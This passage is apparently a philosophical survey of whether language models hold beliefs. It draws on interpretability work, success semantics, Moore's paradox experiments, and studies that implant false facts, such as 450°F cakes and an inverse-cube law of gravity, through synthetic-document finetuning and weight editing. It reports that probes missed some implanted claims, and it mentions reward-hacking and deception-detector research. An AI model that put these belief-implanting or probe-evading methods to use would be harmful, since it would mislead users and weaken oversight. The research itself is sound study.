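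Congdon also points out that a single prompt, such as an instruction to act as a villain, can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. But an actor who plays a villain doesn't change her mind about murder, and an interpreter who only saw her on stage would misunderstand her. The interpreter has to decide which behaviour belongs to the same speaker. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to an entity that lasts through one conversation and its memory, rather than to the network, which may be running thousands of conversations at once. Some inconsistencies remain, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that current systems give no stable verdict on many issues. He thinks consistently correct answers suggest true beliefs, and repeating the same wrong answer suggests a false one.

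### Keeping a log of beliefs

Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how she could work out from these what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody could do this for a real person, because we don't know enough about anybody's brain. Chalmers points out that for an AI system we have nearly all the corresponding information. Researchers can record a network's activity and run it again under different conditions, but they lack a reliable way to work out the system's beliefs from these facts.

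Chalmers calls the search for an AI system's beliefs and desires "propositional interpretability", because these are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad. Finding single concepts isn't enough, since a network in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to identify the attitude, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

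His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would list the first system's attitudes as they arise. In his simple example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. From such a log, we could see what was wrong with Block's machine, which has a reply for every occasion but no judgements or goals to list.

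Current methods achieve only parts of this. Meng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers discusses, found activity in the language model GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it tended to produce "Rome" instead. Its output also began to include advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed more than the completion of one sentence, but apparently less than would change if a person came to believe the tower was in Rome.

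### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against existing theories of belief. Nearly all of these theories require a system to have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act as beliefs and desires would lead it to.

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models pass the first test. They collect five requirements from rival theories of what makes a state represent something, and argue that models meet them all. Two of these, carrying information and having the right training history, are the ones Coelho Mollo and Millière use. The others are that the states affect what the system does, that they take part in recognisable reasoning, and that relations among them mirror relations in the world, as relations among a model's states for colours mirror relations among the colours.

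Much of the evidence comes from Othello-GPT, the board-game model. Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model had not simply memorised games. When the researchers left out of its training every game that began with a particular one of Othello's four opening moves, it played those games just as well.

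The evidence on the second test is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously been the responder. A later version tended to demand less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Both results suggest that the model learned something from playing the other role.

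Goldstein and Levinstein call such results suggestive but not decisive, because small changes in a prompt can make a language model behave very differently. If rewording the rules made the same model greedy, we would have little reason to attribute its earlier generosity to a belief about what the other player would accept. They recommend checking whether a model's strategies persist through such changes.

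They see instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and mention two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second reply allows the model to have beliefs but makes them harder to discover, because the interpreter can no longer treat the model's statements as a guide to what it holds true.

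Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. This raises a related worry about chatbots, because a chatbot's weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still adapt to what it reads during a conversation. It might therefore have short-lived beliefs, even if the information stored in its weights doesn't count as belief.

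Agents that write software provide better evidence than the games. They break a task into parts, edit files, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. We would naturally say that such an agent believed the fault was in one file until a test showed otherwise. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open because the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training and instructions may leave the agent with competing tendencies. The first two reasons seem weak. An employee whose manager sets her goals has beliefs about her work, and so does a person with severe amnesia, at least for a while. The third matters more, because if the tendencies conflict badly enough, no set of beliefs and desires will predict what the agent does.

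### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, would rather not begin with theories of belief or with the workings of networks. They start from what anyone can observe in a conversation with ChatGPT, and argue roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Answering questions in this way implies knowing the answers.
3. Knowing something implies believing it.
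4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

They use similar steps to argue that ChatGPT has desires and intentions, and conclude that it is a complete cognitive agent. They also argue at length against the objections that ChatGPT only "answers" in a loose sense and that, as Mallory thinks, we are pretending.

The argument works only if the second and third lines use "know" in the same sense. In Bernard Williams's sense, which requires reliability but not belief, ChatGPT's record on capital cities may well support the second line, but the third is false. If knowing requires believing, the third line is true, but we need evidence of belief before we can accept the second. Presumably that would be the kind of evidence Goldstein and Levinstein look for.

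The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubts that a bare language model, one that only predicts text, knows or believes anything. He thinks that when we ask it for the capital of Chad, we are really asking which words would be likely to follow ours in human writing. "N'Djamena" is a good answer to both questions. But the bare model has no way to check its answer against the world, and Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world.

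People often make a cruder version of this argument, that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a system that predicts text may do other things by predicting it. Their reply is right, but it doesn't answer Shanahan's point about evidence.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines such debunking arguments, some of which use facts about how a model works, or how developers trained it, to argue that we don't need beliefs to explain its behaviour. Such an argument succeeds only if the explanation without beliefs competes with the one that uses them, and is better. Often the two don't compete. For example, we can explain why someone picks up an umbrella by her neurons and also by her belief that it is raining. Predicting the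 next word can also require reasoning, as in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The explanation "it predicts text" fits any output, so it gives us little idea of what a model will do next.

They accept that some debunking arguments work. A model that learned from people's descriptions of their experiences could produce similar descriptions without having any experiences. It seems a model could also repeat the sentence "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" without believing it, just because the sentence is common in the training text. This explanation works less well when a model uses the fact to solve a problem that nobody has written about.

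Other debunking arguments start from a model's failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor should suspect she has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar failure with an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "This boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Language models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother had died instead.

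But people make mistakes of this kind too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah's Ark. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a belief. Widespread failure would be stronger evidence, because someone who believes something can usually use that belief in many situations.

Tools and the ability to act supply much of what Shanahan finds missing in a bare model. A system that can search the web can check its answers, and one that can buy tickets can act on them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E, in which Google connected a language model to a robot arm that could find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. If such a system is wrong about where the crisps are, the arm grabs the wrong thing or nothing, and the system can try again. This gives an interpreter much more evidence than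 conversation does, though it doesn't prove that the system has beliefs.

### Is there such a thing as quasi-truth?

A chatbot's sentence about N'Djamena can be true, not just quasi-true, even if the chatbot has only quasi-beliefs. It has the quasi-belief that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad if we can interpret it as believing this. The geography teacher believes the same content, which in both cases is true if N'Djamena is the capital of Chad.

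Chalmers takes a similar view of states that few people would call beliefs. He thinks a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings can be true or false, even though it isn't built like a sentence. If a robot vacuum's map shows a wall where there is a doorway, the map is simply wrong. Deflationists have even less reason to introduce quasi-truth, since they don't think truth has a nature that could come in full and lesser versions.

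Whether the state is enough like a belief for rich truth-aptness depends on which behaviour the interpretation explains. If it explains only conversation, Block's machine could have the same quasi-belief, and the sentence may have only thin truth-aptness. But if an internal state about Chad's capital responds to evidence and guides what an agent does, then on the functional account that state is a belief, and the agent's statement can be true or false in the rich sense. Someone who thinks belief also requires consciousness would still call it a quasi-belief.

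## Models taught that cakes bake at 450°F: do they act on what they say?

Most cakes bake at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on thousands of invented documents in which professional bakers use 450°F, then gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. If a model that says "Cakes bake at 450°F" also sets the oven to 450°F, it shows some of the link to action that the functional account of belief requires.

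### Beliefs and successful actions

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that we can tell what a simple creature believes from what would make its actions useful. Suppose a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. This is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and pointless if they aren't. So we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and the belief is true if they are.

In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs. On his view, known as success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief and a desire together produce will fulfil that desire.

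Suppose the model's goal is for the oven to make good cakes, and it writes a program that heats the oven to 450°F. The program will achieve that goal if and only if cakes bake well at 450°F. So the state that led the model to write the program is a belief that cakes bake well at 450°F, and we can identify it without asking the model. The belief is false, because the cakes burn.

But this depends on the model's goal. If the goal is only to write something the user will accept, the program may achieve that even though the cakes burn, and the state behind it would be more like a belief that the user expects 450°F. To tell this belief from a belief about baking, we would need tasks in which being right and being agreeable lead to different actions.

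In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) discusses the objection that an action usually depends on several beliefs at once. Suppose the model also wrongly believes that this oven runs 100 degrees hotter than its setting. It will set the oven to 350°F and the cakes will be fine, although both beliefs are false.

The usual reply is to consider many actions together. The belief about cakes combines with beliefs about thermostats when the model writes oven code, and with beliefs about how ovens wear out when it estimates a bakery's repair bill. The content of the cake belief is whatever must be true for all these actions to succeed when the other beliefs are true.

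Simon Blackburn and Robert Brandom object that true beliefs don't guarantee success. Someone may know where the cookies are but fail to get them because the cupboard is locked and she doesn't know it. Whyte answers that she also believes nothing will get in her way, and that this "no-impediment" belief is false.

Nanay thinks this answer fails on either way of defining no-impediment beliefs. If they are the beliefs we need in order to act at all, the belief that the cupboard is unlocked isn't one of them, because she can set off for the kitchen as long as she doesn't believe it is locked. People also often try things they think may not work. If no-impediment beliefs are defined as whatever beliefs would make success certain, it is trivial that she succeeds when all her beliefs are true, and we learn nothing about the content of any of them.

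Nanay keeps a narrower version of the theory for states that directly guide movement, such as one that represents an apple's location as a person reaches for it. If that state is correct, she is more likely to grasp the apple, whatever else she believes. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that revised versions of the theory don't solve its problems. In any case, the narrower version wouldn't cover the baking model's remarks about cakes, and Ramsey himself excluded beliefs that people consciously assert in words.

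Uncertainty causes a further problem for success semantics. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Ida is 50% confident of something and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if it is false, so her action succeeds if what she half believes is false. Defenders reply that we should ask which actions would succeed if she were certain, but the paper disputes this.

Success semantics, then, has serious problems as a definition of truth conditions, but it is still a good guide to evidence. To find out whether a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, we should give it many tasks in which the temperature matters and see whether that one false belief explains its failures.

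### The deflationist's explanation of success

Deflationists can explain a successful oven program in the same way as Mary's arrival at the party. Consider an ordinary model that has not read the invented documents:

1. The model wants good cakes and believes that cakes bake well at 350°F, so it sets the oven to 350°F.
2. If cakes bake well at 350°F, an oven set to 350°F will make good cakes.
3. The belief is true if and only if cakes bake well at 350°F.
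4. So if the belief is true, the model gets what it wants.

Truth appears only in the third line, which is an instance of the schema. The explanation seems right as far as it goes, but its first line depends on the model having a belief with a certain content. Success semantics is an attempt to explain what gives the belief that content. The two accounts are compatible, and a deflationist might even welcome success semantics, since she needs an account of content that doesn't rely on truth. She would still have to explain what it takes to fulfil a desire. For the baking model, the dispute about truth matters much less than whether the first line is correct.

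### How to implant a false fact

Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. They chose 24 false claims, in four grades of plausibility:

- Nine "egregious" claims contradict basic knowledge. They include the cake temperature, an inverse-cube law of gravity, and honeybees that break the sound barrier.
- Five "subtle" claims sound like technical findings, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
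- Five are about events before the model's training data ends. One is that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it.
- Five are about events after the data ends, such as the claim that the United States never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025.

Each claim came with a detailed description of a world in which it was true. The researchers compared three ways of getting a model to accept the claim.

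The prompting method puts the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 versions, as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

For mechanistic editing, the researchers used an algorithm called AlphaEdit to find where the network stores an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and change it, in this case to 450°F. Meng and colleagues had used an earlier method of this kind to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

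Synthetic document finetuning takes more work. A language model writes about 40,000 documents that treat the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mix these with the same number of ordinary web pages and train the chatbot to predict the text, much as in pretraining. The documents for one claim cost about $80. The model usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with the egregious claims.

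### Using the fact in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to test how generally the models applied the false claim. Practical tasks included writing the smart-oven code or a web page with a recipe. Questions about consequences covered topics such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. "Fermi estimates" were rough calculations, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The results generally exclude ambiguous answers.

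Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false claims in all three kinds of task, though less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Edited models mostly didn't use them. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The trained model cited the invented discovery as a reason for students to enrol, and estimated about $66 million, including some research income. The prompted model also mentioned the discovery but estimated $23 million, close to the edited model's $23.4 million. Such estimates vary a lot, so the trained model's reasoning is better evidence that it used the claim than its total is.

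A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. So a model can give the false answer it was taught about cakes without connecting it to much else, and asking it directly won't reveal this.

### Holding on to the fact under challenge

Prompted and trained models responded differently when challenged. In one test, the researchers used a system prompt to tell each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The model that had been given the false Kansas result in a prompt answered correctly that voters had defeated the amendment, but the model trained on documents answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

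The researchers also showed each model its own earlier answer, said it came from another model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model identified the result of the vote as the error. The trained model raised a confusing quibble about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. When a second model pointed out contradictions in debates, trained models usually defended their claims, while prompted models often gave them up.

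Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, on six of the claims and had it produce up to 1,200 tokens (chunks of text) of reasoning. It switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

The likely explanation is that a prompt doesn't change the network's weights. The model still has what it learned about Kansas in pretraining, and the prompt is just more text to take into account. If another instruction casts doubt on that text, the model relies on its earlier knowledge. Training on documents does change the weights, so when a model tries to fall back on what it "actually believes", the documents have already altered what it falls back on.

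Two experiments provide evidence against the explanation that the trained model is only playing a part. In one, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true. When they removed the instructions, it no longer made the claim. They suggest that such training changes how the model plays a role and leaves its ordinary answers alone. In the other, they set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend dropped the subtle claims and the earlier events much more often than a trained model did. Success semantics calls for this kind of task, because pretending and believing lead to different actions.

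Persistence alone doesn't prove belief. Someone who believes things for reasons should change her mind when she gets good evidence, and a model that never did so would seem to be repeating a claim rather than believing it. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, trained models gave up their false claims much more often. But a search that returned the false account moved the original model about as far toward the false claims. So the models do respond to evidence, but they give web pages too much weight.

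The models also acquire the claims in a strange way. In another experiment, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could recognise the warning when asked about the documents. A person who read 40,000 articles with such a notice would probably not believe them.

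Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training on documents about a single claim also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. This may partly explain why trained models defend false claims so persistently, since a model that is worse at making this distinction has less basis for rejecting them.

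Their own method falls between prompting and training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false claims, with each document's claim placed in a special tag in the prompt. They then tested the model by putting a new claim in the tag. For instance, the tag might contain the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user might ask for the elevation of Canada's capital. A response counted as belief only if the model used the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

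The resulting beliefs still held up less well when challenged than beliefs trained in separately. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this may only have taught it not to reveal where the claim came from.

The evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Slocum and colleagues used probes, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified both prompted and trained-in claims as true, except for the most egregious ones. Probes built to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed all the trained-in claims about later events and three of the five about earlier events.

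### Solving problems with a law it calls false

The gravity model is the hardest to describe. Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces their attraction to a quarter under Newton's inverse-square law, and to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. Slocum and colleagues found that the trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a text that stated this law and asked it to find the error, it could identify the law as false.

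Nobody had told the model to pretend in the physics problems, and training a model to pretend seems to leave its ordinary answers unchanged. This is some evidence against the possibility that it believed Newton's law all along and was only playing along.

Or perhaps the gravity model believed the inverse-cube law and named it as the error only because the question implied there was one. But the Kansas model, given a similar question, named a side issue as the error and kept its main claim. The gravity model probably behaved differently because its pretraining data contained so much about Newton's law that 40,000 documents were not enough to overwrite it all.

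People can be divided in a similar way. A woman who moved house last week may drive to her old address when tired. We would still say she knows where she lives, because she will notice her mistake, turn round, and be less likely to repeat it. A model can also correct itself after criticising an answer, and such criticism substantially reduced belief in the egregious claims. But its weights stay the same, so in the next conversation it is as likely as before to start with the inverse-cube law.

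On Chalmers's view of quasi-beliefs, one could say that each conversation involves a different believer. This helps if one conversation is about solving problems and another is about finding errors, but not if the model switches within a single conversation without learning anything new about gravity.

Success semantics doesn't settle what the model believes either. Its calculations would succeed only if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, and its criticism would succeed only if gravity didn't, so no single belief could underlie both. The model seems to have one state that it uses for calculating and another for checking, and no settled belief about gravity.

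Its answer to a physics problem is still false, so the answer has at least thin truth-aptness. Rich truth-aptness is harder to attribute to the answer, because the state that guides the model's actions seems to be different from the one that responds to reasons. The case for attributing a belief, although a false one, is much stronger for the Kansas model, because it says the same thing about the vote whether it is answering, checking or arguing.

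*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that after researchers implant a belief in a model, they still have to test whether the model has it. They need much the same tests as for an unaltered model, and they face the same worries about role-play and answers that change with the context.

### What models say and what they choose

Other researchers compare what a model says with what it chooses, without changing its beliefs. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) used the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who receives a multiple of it and may send some back. Models playing human characters stated beliefs about how such people would behave, then systematically behaved differently in the game. The paper suggests that models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

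A mismatch like this is hard to interpret if belief comes in degrees. Someone who thinks rain is 40% likely may sensibly carry an umbrella, and this doesn't show that she secretly expects rain. According to *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), if an agent acts roughly rationally on a degree of belief, that degree should contain all the relevant information the agent uses in its decisions. As it rises, the agent should also become more likely to choose the action that is better if the belief is true.

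*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, builds on these conditions. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked for three judgments of probability and 13 decisions. They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back.

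For the strongest models, the number could predict decisions, ranking cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also predicted decisions of types or in areas that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their statistical model. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Less capable models did much worse on all these measures.

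Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking when the event's probability *p* is above one third, because 2*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*. A model should make the same choices if it is told to act whenever the probability is above one third, or told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the problem was worded as a bet. Such effects of wording had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined for this.

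This also suggests a way around the problem of Ida's bet. Her action succeeds if what she half believes is false, so we can learn little about what she believes from that one choice. A series of bets at different odds would show what she believes and how confident she is.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs, and a sceptic could accept all their results. When they let two models reason about the same case several times, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated. So some beliefs may belong to a particular run of the model rather than to the network.

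### From older models to current agents

The Trust Game results are a poor guide to current models because consistency between statements and choices improves with capability, at least in the decisions that Smolin and Wilder studied. A mismatch found in a 2025 model may not appear in newer ones. But all of those results come from single decisions, and an agent that writes and tests oven software makes many in a row, so it has more chances to act inconsistently with what it says it believes.

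*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that moved around grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated what the agents took their situation to be, both by asking them and by reading their internal activity. The agents often had the relevant information but didn't act on it. When the researchers replaced the start of an agent's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its action tended to follow the inserted text. Okcu and colleagues stress that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure, but the results give reason not to assume that an agent will use whatever it represents.

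The belief-depth results are harder to extend to stronger models. Slocum and colleagues tested six of their claims on models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models accepted them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The method also worked very well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, but much stronger models have appeared since. Sutradhar and Roger, whose models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, expect more capable ones to be better at noticing when a claim conflicts with what they know. Slocum and colleagues add that future training might teach models to question their own beliefs, which current reasoning models seldom do.

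Beliefs about what is acceptable may be harder to implant than beliefs about cakes. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. They hoped that a model that believed this could learn to exploit a scoring system without starting to misbehave in other ways, but this didn't work. Apparently, a model can take in what such documents say without its later behaviour changing as we would expect if it held the belief deeply.

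Current agents can also look things up. An agent writing a cake program would probably find 350°F in the first recipe it opened, and in Slocum and colleagues' tests this sort of evidence undermined false claims more than argument did. Checking whether the agent then changed the number in its code would test its belief better than asking it about cakes.

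## "It is raining, but I don't believe it": do a model's statements answer to its beliefs?

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did," even though both halves could be true, since people forget where they have been. Similarly, it may be raining while Robin, who has the curtains drawn, doesn't believe that it is. A friend can say this about her, she can say it tomorrow about today, and she can suppose it for the sake of argument. But she can't sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

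Moore's explanation was that people who assert something imply that they believe it. Robin implies that she believes it is raining, then denies that she does. Others have said that a speaker "represents herself" as believing what she asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes that this phrase is hard to define. Robin doesn't state that she believes it is raining, because "It is raining" can be true whatever she believes. But she does more than an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage, since nobody concludes that the actor believes it.

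The truth schema doesn't reveal anything wrong with Robin's sentence, which is true if and only if it is raining and she doesn't believe that it is. We have to know what asserting a sentence involves to see the problem. So we can use Moore's paradox to test whether a language model connects assertion with belief.

### What a speaker needs before she may assert something

Philosophers disagree about how strong the connection is. Timothy Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows. This would explain why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" also sounds wrong, and why we shouldn't flatly tell someone that her lottery ticket has lost before we have seen the result, however unlikely it was to win. But suppose you read 4.35 from a café clock that, unknown to you, stopped days ago, and it happens to be 4.35 now. You don't know the time, yet it seems proper to tell somebody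 that it is 4.35.

Such cases favour a justification norm, on which one should assert only what one has good reason to believe. A belief norm, which requires only that the speaker believe what she says, seems too weak because it lets her assert a hunch. The two norms also differ over Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Stella breaks the belief norm and the knowledge norm, but she seems to be doing her job properly, as does the geography teacher who follows her textbook on Chad's capital without believing it.

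Experiments on ordinary speakers have given conflicting results. In an early study, John Turri described Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most people said no, which suggests that an assertion has to be true. Later researchers asked whether such a statement was permissible, and most people accepted statements that were reasonable but false, which favours the justification norm. Marsili and Wiegmann attribute the difference to an ambiguity in "should", which can also refer to what would serve Maria's purposes.

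If that is the right norm, a chatbot could satisfy it without believing anything. Developers who train a model to state only what its sources support are training it to do what Stella does when she makes a statement about evolution that doesn't express her belief. Meeting the standard of justification is therefore weak evidence of rich truth-aptness. To establish rich truth-aptness, we need to know whether a model's statements depend on its beliefs.

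### Robin and the side gate

*Assertion and Belief*, by Anshun Asher Zheng and colleagues, tests whether models notice Moore's paradox. The researchers used 200 simple propositions, such as that the side gate is closed, and made three sentences from each:

- The Moorean sentence was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- The coherent sentence was "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
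- The contradiction was "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They told 12 models that a person called Robin had said one of these sentences, and asked whether this made sense. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least, which is also how people rank them.

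A model might have learned only that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To check this, Zheng and colleagues reworded the sentences and put other text between the two halves. The models generally accepted the new versions no more often than the originals.

The researchers also kept the words and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." The remark makes sense here because she isn't vouching for the worksheet. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence was 53 percentage points higher than in a version where Robin makes the whole remark as her own comment when the models reasoned before answering, and 40 points higher when they didn't. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

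Most of the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it, rather than finding any odd remark more acceptable in a classroom. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", none of which she was reading from the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it.

### Speaking for Robin and listening to her

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They used a standard theory of conversation, the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works backwards from a sentence to the situation of the person who said it:

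P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

The last term is the probability that a speaker in that situation would choose that sentence. If she would never choose it, the term is zero, and the listener should rule out the situation however likely it was beforehand.

Four situations show how the norms of assertion matter here:

| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | May she say it under the belief norm? | May she say it under the justification norm? |
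|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has checked and believes it | No | No | No |
| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no view | Yes | No | No |
| The gate is closed and looked closed to her, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | Yes | No | Yes |
| The gate is open, as she knows, but she is reading out notes that say it is closed | No | Yes, since she isn't asserting it | Yes, since she isn't asserting it |

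The third situation is like a visit to a glass skywalk by someone who has seen the inspection results but still expects the floor to give way. She has good grounds for saying that the skywalk is safe, and she is right that she doesn't believe it.

The researchers used 12 situations, most of them based on the models' own suggestions about why Robin might have spoken. In one task, each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In another, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. The two sets of ratings should satisfy the formula.

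When they spoke for Robin, most models followed the belief norm. In the skywalk-like situation, they expected her to say that the gate was not closed, despite her evidence, and most ruled out the Moorean sentence. Yet as listeners, many of the same models judged that a person who said the Moorean sentence might well be in that situation. With reasoning switched on, models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations as listeners that they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to know the paradox only as "a fact about sentences", not as a rule that speakers have to follow.

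### Have the models only learned a fact about sentences?

The mismatch is less clear than it looks, because it depends on how small a number must be to count as "never". Speaking for Robin in the skywalk-like situation, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 76% of the weight to the sentence saying the gate was not closed and only 4% to the Moorean sentence. The researchers treat such a small share as hedging, since a model may rate a sentence 1 out of 10 instead of 0. But this model gave the Moorean sentence a small share in every situation. If all 12 situations are equally likely beforehand, the formula turns the 4% into about 15%, close to the 17% the model gave this situation as a listener.

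This also helps explain how people interpret what they hear. Someone who believes that the gate is open is unlikely to say such an odd sentence, but if she does, a conflict between her feelings and her evidence is one of the better explanations. Some mismatches remain. When Robin's evidence conflicts and she thinks the gate is probably open, the formula gives about 4%, whereas the Qwen model gave 11%.

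The worksheet experiment also fits badly with "a fact about sentences", because the judgement changed while the sentence stayed the same. The models seem instead to have learned that people who sincerely assert something imply that they believe it. They may well apply this as a remembered rule rather than work it out from Robin's state of mind. Many of their written reasoning traces cite the rule or name Moore, though such traces may not show what led to an answer. But a philosophy student might also reject the sentence because she remembers a lecture. The researchers ran the speaker and listener tasks only on models, so we don't know how consistent people's answers would be across the two tasks.

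In any case, Robin is a fictional speaker, and a model could judge her remarks perfectly without having any beliefs, just as someone who has never played chess can learn from a rule book which moves are illegal. And a toddler who says "Zoo!" may believe she went to the zoo long before she can see anything odd in Moore's sentence. The experiment is evidence of what models understand about assertion, but it doesn't show whether their own statements depend on what they believe.

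A chatbot can also produce Moorean sentences. Suppose it prints "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, but as a language model I don't have beliefs." The remark is as absurd as Robin's if the chatbot is asserting the first half as a person would, but if the second half is true, the remark is more like Robin's reading from the worksheet. To find out which, we would have to compare what the chatbot says with other evidence of what it believes.

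### What models say under pressure

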